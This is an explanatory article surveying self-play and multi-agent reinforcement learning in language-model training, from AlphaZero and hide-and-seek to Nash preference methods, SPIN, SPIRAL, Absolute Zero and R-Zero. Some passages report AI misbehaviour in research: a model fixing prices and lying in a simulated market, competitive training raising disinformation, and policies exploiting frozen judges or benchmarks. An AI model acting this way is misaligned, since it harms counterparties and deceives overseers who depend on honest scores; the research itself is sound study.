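# How Much Self-Play and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Goes into Frontier Language Models

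## What self-play and multi-agent training are, and how to count them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages, and in the later stages the model practises tasks and receives scores for its attempts. It can practise alone or with others. In self-play, the model's opponent, partner or task-setter is the model itself, a copy or an earlier version. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the wider field, in which several systems act in the same setting and each one's results depend on what the others do. These methods produced some of the strongest game-playing programs of the 2010s. There is only partial public information about how much companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use them in their leading ("frontier") language models, and the amount depends on which training methods one counts.

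### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation more probable. Accurate prediction requires knowledge beyond grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the method of multiplication, and that continuing an argument on a web forum requires some model of the people arguing, including their goals and temperaments. They call the characters a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

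All later training is post-training. Its simplest form is imitation: people or other models write good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict documents. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a loop. Take a prompt, sample responses from the model, give each response a number for its quality, and change the weights so that responses with high numbers become more probable. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the model in training is the policy, a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The quantity that training pushes up is the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

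r(x, y)/c − D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the penalty D relative to the reward. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from a reference copy, typically the model after imitation training. The penalty keeps the language fluent and makes it harder to earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

Rewards come from two main sources. In RL from human preferences, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as scores. In RL with checkable rewards, a program scores each answer by checking whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests.

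What RL can add depends heavily on what the model could already do. Clay and colleagues tried to teach several small models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. A model that never produced it in 10,000 samples still never did after training, because it had never produced anything to reinforce. On one competition mathematics problem, training raised a model's success rate from 4% to 10% with an all-or-nothing reward, and to 92% when a judge gave credit for intermediate steps. These are toy experiments on single targets, but they matter for self-play because a learning opponent or task-setter changes which behaviours a model tries and which attempts are rewarded.

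### Self-play in games

Self-play is much older than language models. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces it back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started from random moves, given only the rules. It played both sides, scored each finished game +1, 0 or −1, and trained its network to predict the result and to favor the moves that its look-ahead search favored. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

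OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment clearly shows why training against opponents is useful. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams into a simulated room with boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 if all of them stayed out of sight and −1 otherwise, the seekers scored the reverse, and neither team earned anything for touching an object. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. About 75 million rounds later, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and after 10 million more, the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the room. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge. By 380 million rounds, however, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built. Baker and colleagues call this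 process an "autocurriculum", because each side's progress creates the next problem for the other side to solve.

Self-play is harder to use in games that require cooperation with people. In a finite game between two players with opposed interests, suitable self-play converges on a policy that nobody can beat on average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) explains that this guarantee disappears once players need allies, because agents that have only played themselves may settle on conventions that humans do not share. An earlier agent from the same team at Meta was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans. For CICERO, their 2022 program, the team therefore trained a language model to imitate messages from human games and connected it to a planner that had learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far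 from human play. Across 40 online games, CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. The penalty works much like the drift term in the formula above.

Language models also get a sparser training signal than AlphaZero did. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, host Dwarkesh Patel says that AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, while simple RL on a language model must work out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. So self-play's success at Go does not by itself show that it will work for text.

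### Three questions to ask of any training arrangement

*Does a rollout contain more than one acting model?* A model acts if it produces moves, messages or work that another party has to deal with during the rollout. A model that only grades the finished result counts as part of the scoring rule.

*Do the other parties also learn?* A frozen counterpart takes part, but its weights do not change. In co-training, both parties change, together or in turns. *Search Self-play* (2025) draws this distinction among language models that practise on machine-written problems. Some projects train only the solver, while others also train the problem-writer. The parties can also share one set of weights. *SPELL* (2025) separates methods in which several distinct models evolve together from methods in which one model plays every role. In the single-model methods, each update also changes the partner. Baker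 and colleagues gave all their agents the same weights. When they tried separate weights, the same six stages of strategy appeared, but training took more rounds.

The distinction between a frozen party and a learning one can be unclear. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its practice games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a newer one won more than 55% of games against it. The version generating the games was frozen between replacements, but over the whole run it improved along with the learner. The distinction matters because a learner can memorise and exploit the fixed behaviour of a permanently frozen party. A party that learns keeps changing, which gives the learner new problems but can also lead the two to cycle through the same strategies.

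*Are the rewards shared, separate or competitive?* Shared rewards give every party the same score. With competitive rewards, one party's gain is another's loss, and in the purely competitive case the scores add up to zero. Separate rewards give each party its own goal, which may conflict with the others'. A single setup can mix these types, as in hide-and-seek, where rewards were shared within a team and competitive between teams.

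### One coding task, six arrangements

Take a program that miscalculates shipping costs. The model in training, the solver, must repair it, and hidden tests check the result.

| Arrangement | Acting models in a rollout | Do the others learn? | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone solver | One | There are no others | The solver's only |
| Frozen judge grades the finished repair | One | No | The solver's only |
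| Simulated user explains what the shop wants | Two | No | The solver's only |
| Frozen subagents each repair a part | Several | No | The orchestrator's only |
| Co-trained task-setter plants the bug | Two | Yes | Separate, partly competitive |
| Co-trained rival repairs the same bug | Two | Yes | Competitive |

The judge is a second model, but it affects the solver only after the repair is finished, so its presence alone doesn't make the arrangement multi-agent. A simulated user interacts with the solver during the task. The solver has to ask it questions, cope with vague replies and decide when the user is satisfied. This gives the solver some social practice, though the simulated user doesn't learn. With subagents, the model in training is the orchestrator, which learns to divide the work and check the results, while its helpers stay unchanged. If those helpers are earlier copies of the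 orchestrator, the arrangement also meets the definition of self-play, and if the developer replaces them with newer copies from time to time, it becomes closer to co-training.

The task-setter follows a template that *SPADE* credits to a 2017 paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, in which one agent proposes challenges and another solves them. A setter rewarded whenever the solver fails will plant bugs that nobody could repair, so a sensible designer rewards it for bugs that the solver repairs some of the time, which gives the two partly shared interests. Rivals have no shared interest if the faster repair earns +1 and the slower one −1. Each then gains as much by slowing the other down as by speeding up, and a model might discover this if the two share a machine.

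Two of the six rows count as multi-agent training under a strict definition, which requires several parties to learn, and four count under a loose one, which requires only that several models act. A developer could truthfully report using "multi-agent environments" if it trained only with simulated customers, a setup very different from hide-and-seek.

Self-play and multi-agent training differ from running many agents at the time of use. A company can run a hundred copies of a model on one project even if the model was trained alone, and AlphaZero, which learned entirely through self-play, can be run as a single agent against a human. Groups of deployed models may also adapt to one another without further training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that placed language models in a repeated social dilemma and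 let later generations of agents inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating at around 80–90%, GPT-4 groups started near 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The gap presumably comes from how the developers built these models, but we can't tell from the result whether any of them interacted with other agents in training.

### Four meanings of "how much"

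The weakest claim, presence, is that some multi-agent training took place at some stage of a model's training. A single paragraph in a technical report can establish this, and the claim holds even if the amount was trivial.

The share of environments is the fraction of training tasks that are multi-agent. An environment is a task together with its tools, other parties and scoring rule. The share of RL compute, meaning the computation spent on this kind of training, can be very different. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, 50 of them multi-agent, and samples all of them equally often. Multi-agent environments are then 5% of the total, but if each of their rollouts takes ten times the computation of an ordinary one, they use about a third of the RL compute. Their share of all training compute, including pretraining, is smaller. The compute shares also depend on whether one counts the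 computation used by models that aren't being trained, such as a frozen model playing a customer or subagent. Generating practice games can take far more computation than learning from them. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 chips of a newer generation to train the network.

Most people want to know how multi-agent training affects behaviour, which is the hardest thing to establish. Doing so requires two training runs that differ only in the multi-agent part, and a test that both models can take. Baker and colleagues did something like this when they transferred their hide-and-seek agents to tests of navigation, construction and memory of hidden objects. On some of the tests, these agents learned faster or scored higher in the end than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were not drastic. One cannot infer the effect from the amount of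 compute, because a short run may change a habit that months of other training did not.

### Imitation or selection

The answer matters because a model's social behaviour can have two different origins, which call for different remedies. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The model may have been playing a ruthless trader, a character it learned from human text. The remedy would then be to change the text or the character that post-training draws out of it. Or training may have reinforced this behaviour because it won, in which case the developer would have to change the opponents and the scoring instead.

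Experimental evidence supports the first route. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect remained after post-training.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues from evolution that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression and deception, especially where agents succeed by outperforming others. As remedies, it proposes environments that reward cooperation, ordered from easy to hard, and tests against a variety of other agents. It also notes that models may learn vengefulness from human data, so finding the trait in a finished model does not establish where it came from. When the survey appeared, it was an open question whether agents rewarded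 for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

El and Zou (2025) partly answer this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had each of two models, with about 8 billion parameters, write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between the entries in each pair, and each model was trained on its winners. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, though several of the rises started from very low rates. In social media posts, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. These changes followed a single pass over 1,024 items per domain. But both entries in each contest came from the same model and the audience did not learn, so the results are evidence about training on winning entries without a rival that adapts.

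Imitation and competition can also work together. If an all-or-nothing reward mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, as Clay and colleagues found, competition would select among humanlike behaviours the model had learned by imitation. At the other extreme, AlphaZero learned goal-directed play without any human examples. Marks and colleagues cite it as proof that RL can create such behaviour from scratch, and they think a massive expansion of post-training would give language models more opportunity to acquire it. They had not noticed their imitation-based account predicting any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

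## Preference training that treats two answers as a game

Several methods for training language models, most of them published in 2023 and 2024, have "self-play" or "Nash" in their names. In these methods, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the training algorithm treats the answers as moves by rival players. The methods are meant to address a weakness in ordinary training on human preferences, which reduces each answer to a single score.

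### Why one score is not enough

A reward model usually gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that

chance that y beats y′ = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so all answers must fit into a single ranking.

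Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A 70% preference requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so A would have to score 0.85 above B, and B 0.85 above C. A would then score 1.69 above C, which predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. RL on those scores gives the same reward to a policy that always answers A and one that varies its answers. But a policy that always answers C would beat the one that always answers A 70% of the time.

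Such a circle can arise even if no individual's preferences are circular. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each of three groups has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Group 1 prefers the second answer to the first, group 2 the first to the third, and group 3 the third to the second. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry score always gives the first answer. If group 1 grows to slightly more than a third, the policy switches to always giving the second. With the original group sizes, the game-based solution gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these shares change only gradually as the group sizes change.

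It is less clear how often real preferences are circular enough to matter. Munos and colleagues trained one model to compare two summaries directly and another of the same size to score each summary separately. Agreement with held-out human judgments peaked at about 78% for the first model and about 76% for the second, so scoring summaries separately lost little accuracy, at least on that task.

### The game, and one step of it

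In the game, each of two players chooses a policy. A player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the chance that the judge prefers an answer from its policy π to one from the other player's policy π′, averaged over prompts. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the rewards are competitive. The goal is the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is the policy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent is hardest for it. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. No other policy beats it more than half the time. In the circular example, it gives each answer one third of the time, and every answer wins (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3, or half, of its contests against that mixture.

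Both players face the same problem, so one model can play both sides. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classic rule for learning in such games:

new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(η × chance that y beats the current policy)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1 and a model that currently gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one step looks like this:

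| Answer | Current probability | Chance of beating the current policy | Probability × exp(chance) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.841 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.466 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.343 | 0.21 |

C wins most often because A, which it beats, is the commonest answer. B loses ground for the same reason.

A real model has far too many possible answers for such a table, so Wu and colleagues' method, SPPO, samples several answers per prompt and has a judge model compare them. It then adjusts the model so that the logarithm of new p(y)/old p(y) moves toward η × (win rate − ½). This makes answers that win more than half their comparisons more probable and the rest less probable.

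### Why the average settles and the last policy does not

Repeating this step makes the model cycle among the three answers instead of settling at one third each. As C becomes more common, B starts to win more, because B beats C. As B becomes more common, A wins more, and A's rise then favors C again. With η = 1, a full cycle takes more than 50 rounds.

The laps also drift outward, as the product of the three probabilities shows. This product is largest, at 1/27 or about 0.0370, when all three are equal. It falls from 0.0300 to 0.0299 in the step shown in the table, and it keeps falling in every later round. The three win chances always add up to 1.5, so each step multiplies the product by exp(1.5η)/Z³, where Z is the sum of the fourth column. The current policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so Z is at least exp(η/2) and the factor is at most 1.

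The average policy, however, does approach equilibrium. With small steps, the path is almost a closed loop, so A's probability returns to where it began after one lap. The rounds in which A won more than half its contests must have cancelled those in which it won less, so its average win chance was 50%. The same goes for B and C. The only mixture against which all three win half the time is one third each, so that must be the average policy over the lap. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average of T policies approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

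Developers normally release the last model, though, and using the average would mean storing every version and picking one at random for each answer. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the model plays against a blend of itself and its starting version. The blend damps the circling, so the last policy converges, but to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes drift from the starting model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) later presented a method whose last policy converges in the original game, which has no such penalty. All these proofs assume that each step can be carried out almost exactly, which training a neural network on samples does not guarantee.

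### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their idea on summarization. They trained several versions of a small model for 10,000 steps each, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge, then used a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the results. The best Nash-MD version beat a baseline trained with standard RL on human preferences 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat it 49% of the time. A version trained only against the frozen starting model beat that model 94% of the time but the baseline only 15% of the time, so it seems to have learned to exploit its frozen opponent. The researchers meant the experiment as a demonstration and did not claim that Nash learning is better.

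*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which needs no judge. The current model answers prompts from a dataset that already contains good answers. The next version learns to prefer the dataset's answers to the current model's, and then generates the answers for the following round. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later gains shrank toward zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target answers limits how much the method can improve a model. The target answers came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human, so SPIN was in effect learning more from another developer's outputs.

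Most of the other methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In iterative DPO, the updated model writes new answers for each round. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer's reward as its win rate against the current policy and proves that an idealized algorithm converges to equilibrium on average. In the practical version, the Microsoft team used GPT-4 both to judge answers and to write competing ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model, Orca-2.5, raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts.

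SPPO used far less help, with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters and about 60,000 prompts with no answers from a stronger model. Wu and colleagues reached length-adjusted win rates of 28.5% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B, on the same benchmark and against the same opponent.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the outside judge and had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers, then trained it on the resulting preferences for three rounds of iterative DPO. The model improved at both answering and grading, and it outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that self-rewarding training saturates quickly because it does too little to improve the judging. Adding a step in which the model judges its own judgments raised Llama 3 8B's score on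 AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

These numbers deserve some suspicion. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization from its published description and ran it on two other models, in experiments dating from 2024. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 45.3% against GPT-4o, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The gains carried over to both models, but GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length. Tsai and colleagues also cite a finding that a program returning the same specially crafted text to every prompt can score 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

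Their comparisons also suggest that a good part of the improvement comes from learning from a stronger teacher model. Leaving out the teacher's answers, or not reusing pairs from earlier rounds, lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, while varying the number of the model's own answers per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. Tsai and colleagues describe the practical algorithm as a form of iterative DPO that does not inherit the theory's guarantees.

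### Imitation in disguise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that self-play fine-tuning is a form of adversarial imitation learning, which robotics researchers have used for years. In this method, a scorer learns to rate an expert's behavior above a learner's, and the learner changes to raise its rating. The contest ends when the scorer can no longer tell the two apart, because by then the learner has copied the expert.

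SPIN seems to lack a scorer, but Li and colleagues show that the model contains one. If a policy maximizes a score r while a penalty of strength β keeps it near its previous version, the best new policy is

new p(y) ∝ old p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Solving this for the score r(y), and ignoring a constant, gives r(y) = β × log(new p(y)/old p(y)). An answer's score therefore depends on how much more probable the new model makes it than the old model did, so a single update trains both the scorer and the learner. The apparent match between two generations of a model is a way of moving its answers closer to those in the dataset.

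The argument has some practical support. It implies that SPIN's scores can grow without limit, which may make training unstable. Li and colleagues designed a variant with bounded scores and tested it on models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. After three rounds, the variant raised the smallest model's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 67.6 to 71.9. SPIN reached 68.3, and ordinary imitation training reached 69.7. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the variant gained only half a point. The theory assumes that the model can match the expert, and its guarantee again covers the average policy, not the last one.

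The case for calling SPIN imitation is close to complete, since Chen and colleagues had already proved that training settles only when the model's answers match the target data. Li and colleagues extend the argument to SPPO by treating the judge's preferred answers as the expert's, but "imitation" fits less well there. The judge chooses among fresh answers in every round, so the target moves as the model improves, and no fixed dataset limits how good the answers can get. Training a model on its own best answers, as chosen by the judge, is closer to selection than to imitation.

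### Did developers adopt it?

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta worked on these methods, so the largest developers certainly knew of them. There is much weaker evidence that any flagship model was trained with them. The clearest example of a named model trained with a named method is Orca-2.5 with Direct Nash Optimization, reported in the paper that introduced the method. As of November 2026, Tsai and colleagues had found no public implementation of the method's practical version and no independent re-implementation before their own. This suggests little uptake outside Microsoft, but it doesn't show what Microsoft or anyone else did internally.

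Other models mentioned in this literature used simpler recipes. Zephyr-7b-beta, an open-weight model that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, was trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs. Wu and colleagues modelled their experiments on Snorkel, a model trained with iterative DPO. Neither recipe requires treating training as a game. However, *RSPO* (2025) observes that most self-play alignment methods follow one common loop, and in practice that loop can be hard to tell from iterative DPO. A developer that reports "online preference optimization" could be using SPPO, plain DPO on fresh answers, or something in between, so the label alone is not enough to establish whether anyone was aiming for an equilibrium.

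Developers also have a reason not to treat preference training as a game. Tsai and colleagues cite research that traces much of the advantage of online preference training to learning from answers the current model has just written, which requires no game theory. They cite another study in which refreshing the answers only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them continuously.

By 2026 preference training was one stage among several. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes recent systems as combining imitation and preference optimization with online RL, feedback from verifiers and, at later stages, transfer from a teacher model. It gives RL with checkable rewards a central place. These new stages mostly added to preference training rather than replacing it, but they probably made treating it as a game less attractive.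 When a program marks an answer to a mathematics problem right or wrong, one score per answer is enough. Right answers always beat wrong ones, so preferences cannot form a circle, the problem that motivated Nash learning. That problem remains for essays, advice and other work that has no answer key.

This evidence doesn't show whether any frontier model's production training used Nash learning, Direct Nash Optimization or SPPO. If a developer did use one, it may have differed little in practice from repeated preference training.

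### Two answers, no conversation

These methods count as self-play, and in SPPO the reward is also competitive, but the agents don't interact socially. Each player writes its answer without seeing the other's. The players exchange no messages, and neither can help, threaten, mislead or obstruct the other. The rival's answer matters only afterwards, when the judge compares the two. By contrast, when models set tasks for each other, the setter's choice changes the problem the solver faces.

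Li and colleagues treat each exchange as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a score. The response doesn't affect any later state. A negotiation cannot fit this form because each offer changes what the other side does next. Some versions handle longer conversations, but even in those, the two policies can compete over which handles a user better without interacting with each other.

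A developer could run SPPO for months without giving its model any practice at bargaining, forming alliances or detecting a partner's lies. The training could still change how the model treats people, because the judge determines which answers win, and a judge that rewards flattery or false confidence will produce more of both. El and Zou's contests before a simulated audience had much the same structure, and harmful content mostly rose in them.

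## Experiments with games and self-set tasks

In another group of experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, copies of a model play games against each other, or one role writes problems for another to solve. The parties in these experiments interact, whereas in preference games two answers compete without either changing the problem the other has to solve. When both sides learn, this is multi-agent training in the strict sense, and it is the closest that language-model research has come to AlphaZero or hide-and-seek.

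### Games against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players bargain over resources. The same model, with the same weights, plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Rewards come only at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

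The two seats are often unequal. Suppose that the first player in tic-tac-toe earns +0.3 per game on average and the second player −0.3. The usual way to steady this kind of training is to subtract the average reward, so that only better-than-usual results count as successes. But the players' rewards always cancel, so the average over both seats is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, b, for each seat in each game:

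b ← α × b + (1 − α) × R

credit for the game = R − b

Here R is the result and α sets how slowly the average moves. In the example, a win from the first seat earns a credit of 0.7 and a win from the harder second seat earns 1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first 200 steps, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

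Liu and colleagues found that practice at these games improved scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They also compared self-play with training a model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
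| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had no post-training, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two already had post-training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Ordinary post-training might therefore have produced much of the same improvement. The game results also suggest this. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 18.7% for the base model and 57.6% for a model with ordinary instruction training.

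Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, achieving most of the gain from training on all three games. The model can hardly have learned olympiad mathematics from a three-card game, so the training probably strengthened habits it already had. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in game transcripts and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit what Clay and colleagues found, that RL mostly amplifies what a model already does occasionally.

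Training against an opponent that was also learning did make a difference. When the model trained against a frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its progress on the reasoning tests levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited this opponent. When the opponent played random moves, training collapsed. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so its opponent never became easy to beat.

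A language model can also learn from self-play without interacting with another agent itself. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate game networks through extensive self-play in the style of AlphaZero, then turned the networks' search records into written explanations of moves. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained on these explanations improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests.

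### One role sets the tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model switches between two roles. As the setter, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees part of this material and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks every answer, and the system discards programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

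The difficulty of the tasks affects how much the solver learns. In a common form of RL, the solver attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose it makes ten attempts, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, none is above average and the solver learns nothing. If five succeed, every attempt is 0.5 from the average. If only one succeeds, it is 0.9 above the average, but the nine failures are only 0.1 below. The average squared distance from the mean is p(1 − p), where p is the share of successes, and it is largest when p is one half.

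Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward their setter on this basis. Absolute Zero uses a different rule:

| Successes in ten attempts | Learning signal, p(1 − p) | Setter's reward in R-Zero, 1 − 2 × the distance of p from ½ | Setter's reward in Absolute Zero, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

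Absolute Zero also gives no reward for a task that the solver never solves. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as favoring moderate difficulty.

R-Zero has no Python interpreter to supply answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and p is the share of attempts that match that answer. The setter and solver are separate models that start from the same weights and take turns training. In each round, the setter trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its ten answers agree.

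Both methods improved small models. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. The gain from Absolute Zero grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score from 42.6 to about 49 in three rounds. Absolute Zero came from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University, and R-Zero came from Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and three American universities.

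If a frozen setter does nearly as well as one that learns, a developer can prompt a model to write problems and doesn't need multi-agent training in the strict sense. In Absolute Zero, the average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4 when only the solver was trained and to 46.8 when both roles were trained, so training the setter accounted for a fifth of the gain. In R-Zero, it accounted for about a third of the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base and between two-thirds and three-quarters for the three other models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Absolute Zero setter may have gained little because the two roles interfere with each other inside one model.

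### Experiments at Meta and Google DeepMind

Researchers at Meta have published several versions of this idea. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, begins with a fully competitive one. A reward model scores the solver's answers, and the setter receives the negative of the average score, so its reward rises as the solver's answers get worse. After 1,000 rounds, the setter was requesting instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank of air.

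Some of these runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to score well by answering most requests in Python, whether or not they called for code. Kuba and colleagues therefore gave both players an additional score, based on the original model's rating of the quality of each exchange. The game was then no longer purely competitive, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

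The resulting 3-billion-parameter model won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting version. An unchanged model would win a third, lose a third and tie a third. Ordinary RL on an existing set of prompts reached 40.9%. Self-play therefore did about as well without those prompts, which is valuable to a developer that has none but less so to a company with millions of user conversations.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the setter reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model, acting as solver, has to answer without seeing the passage. The setter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The team, at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, included Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, whose 2017 paper introduced the setter-and-solver template.

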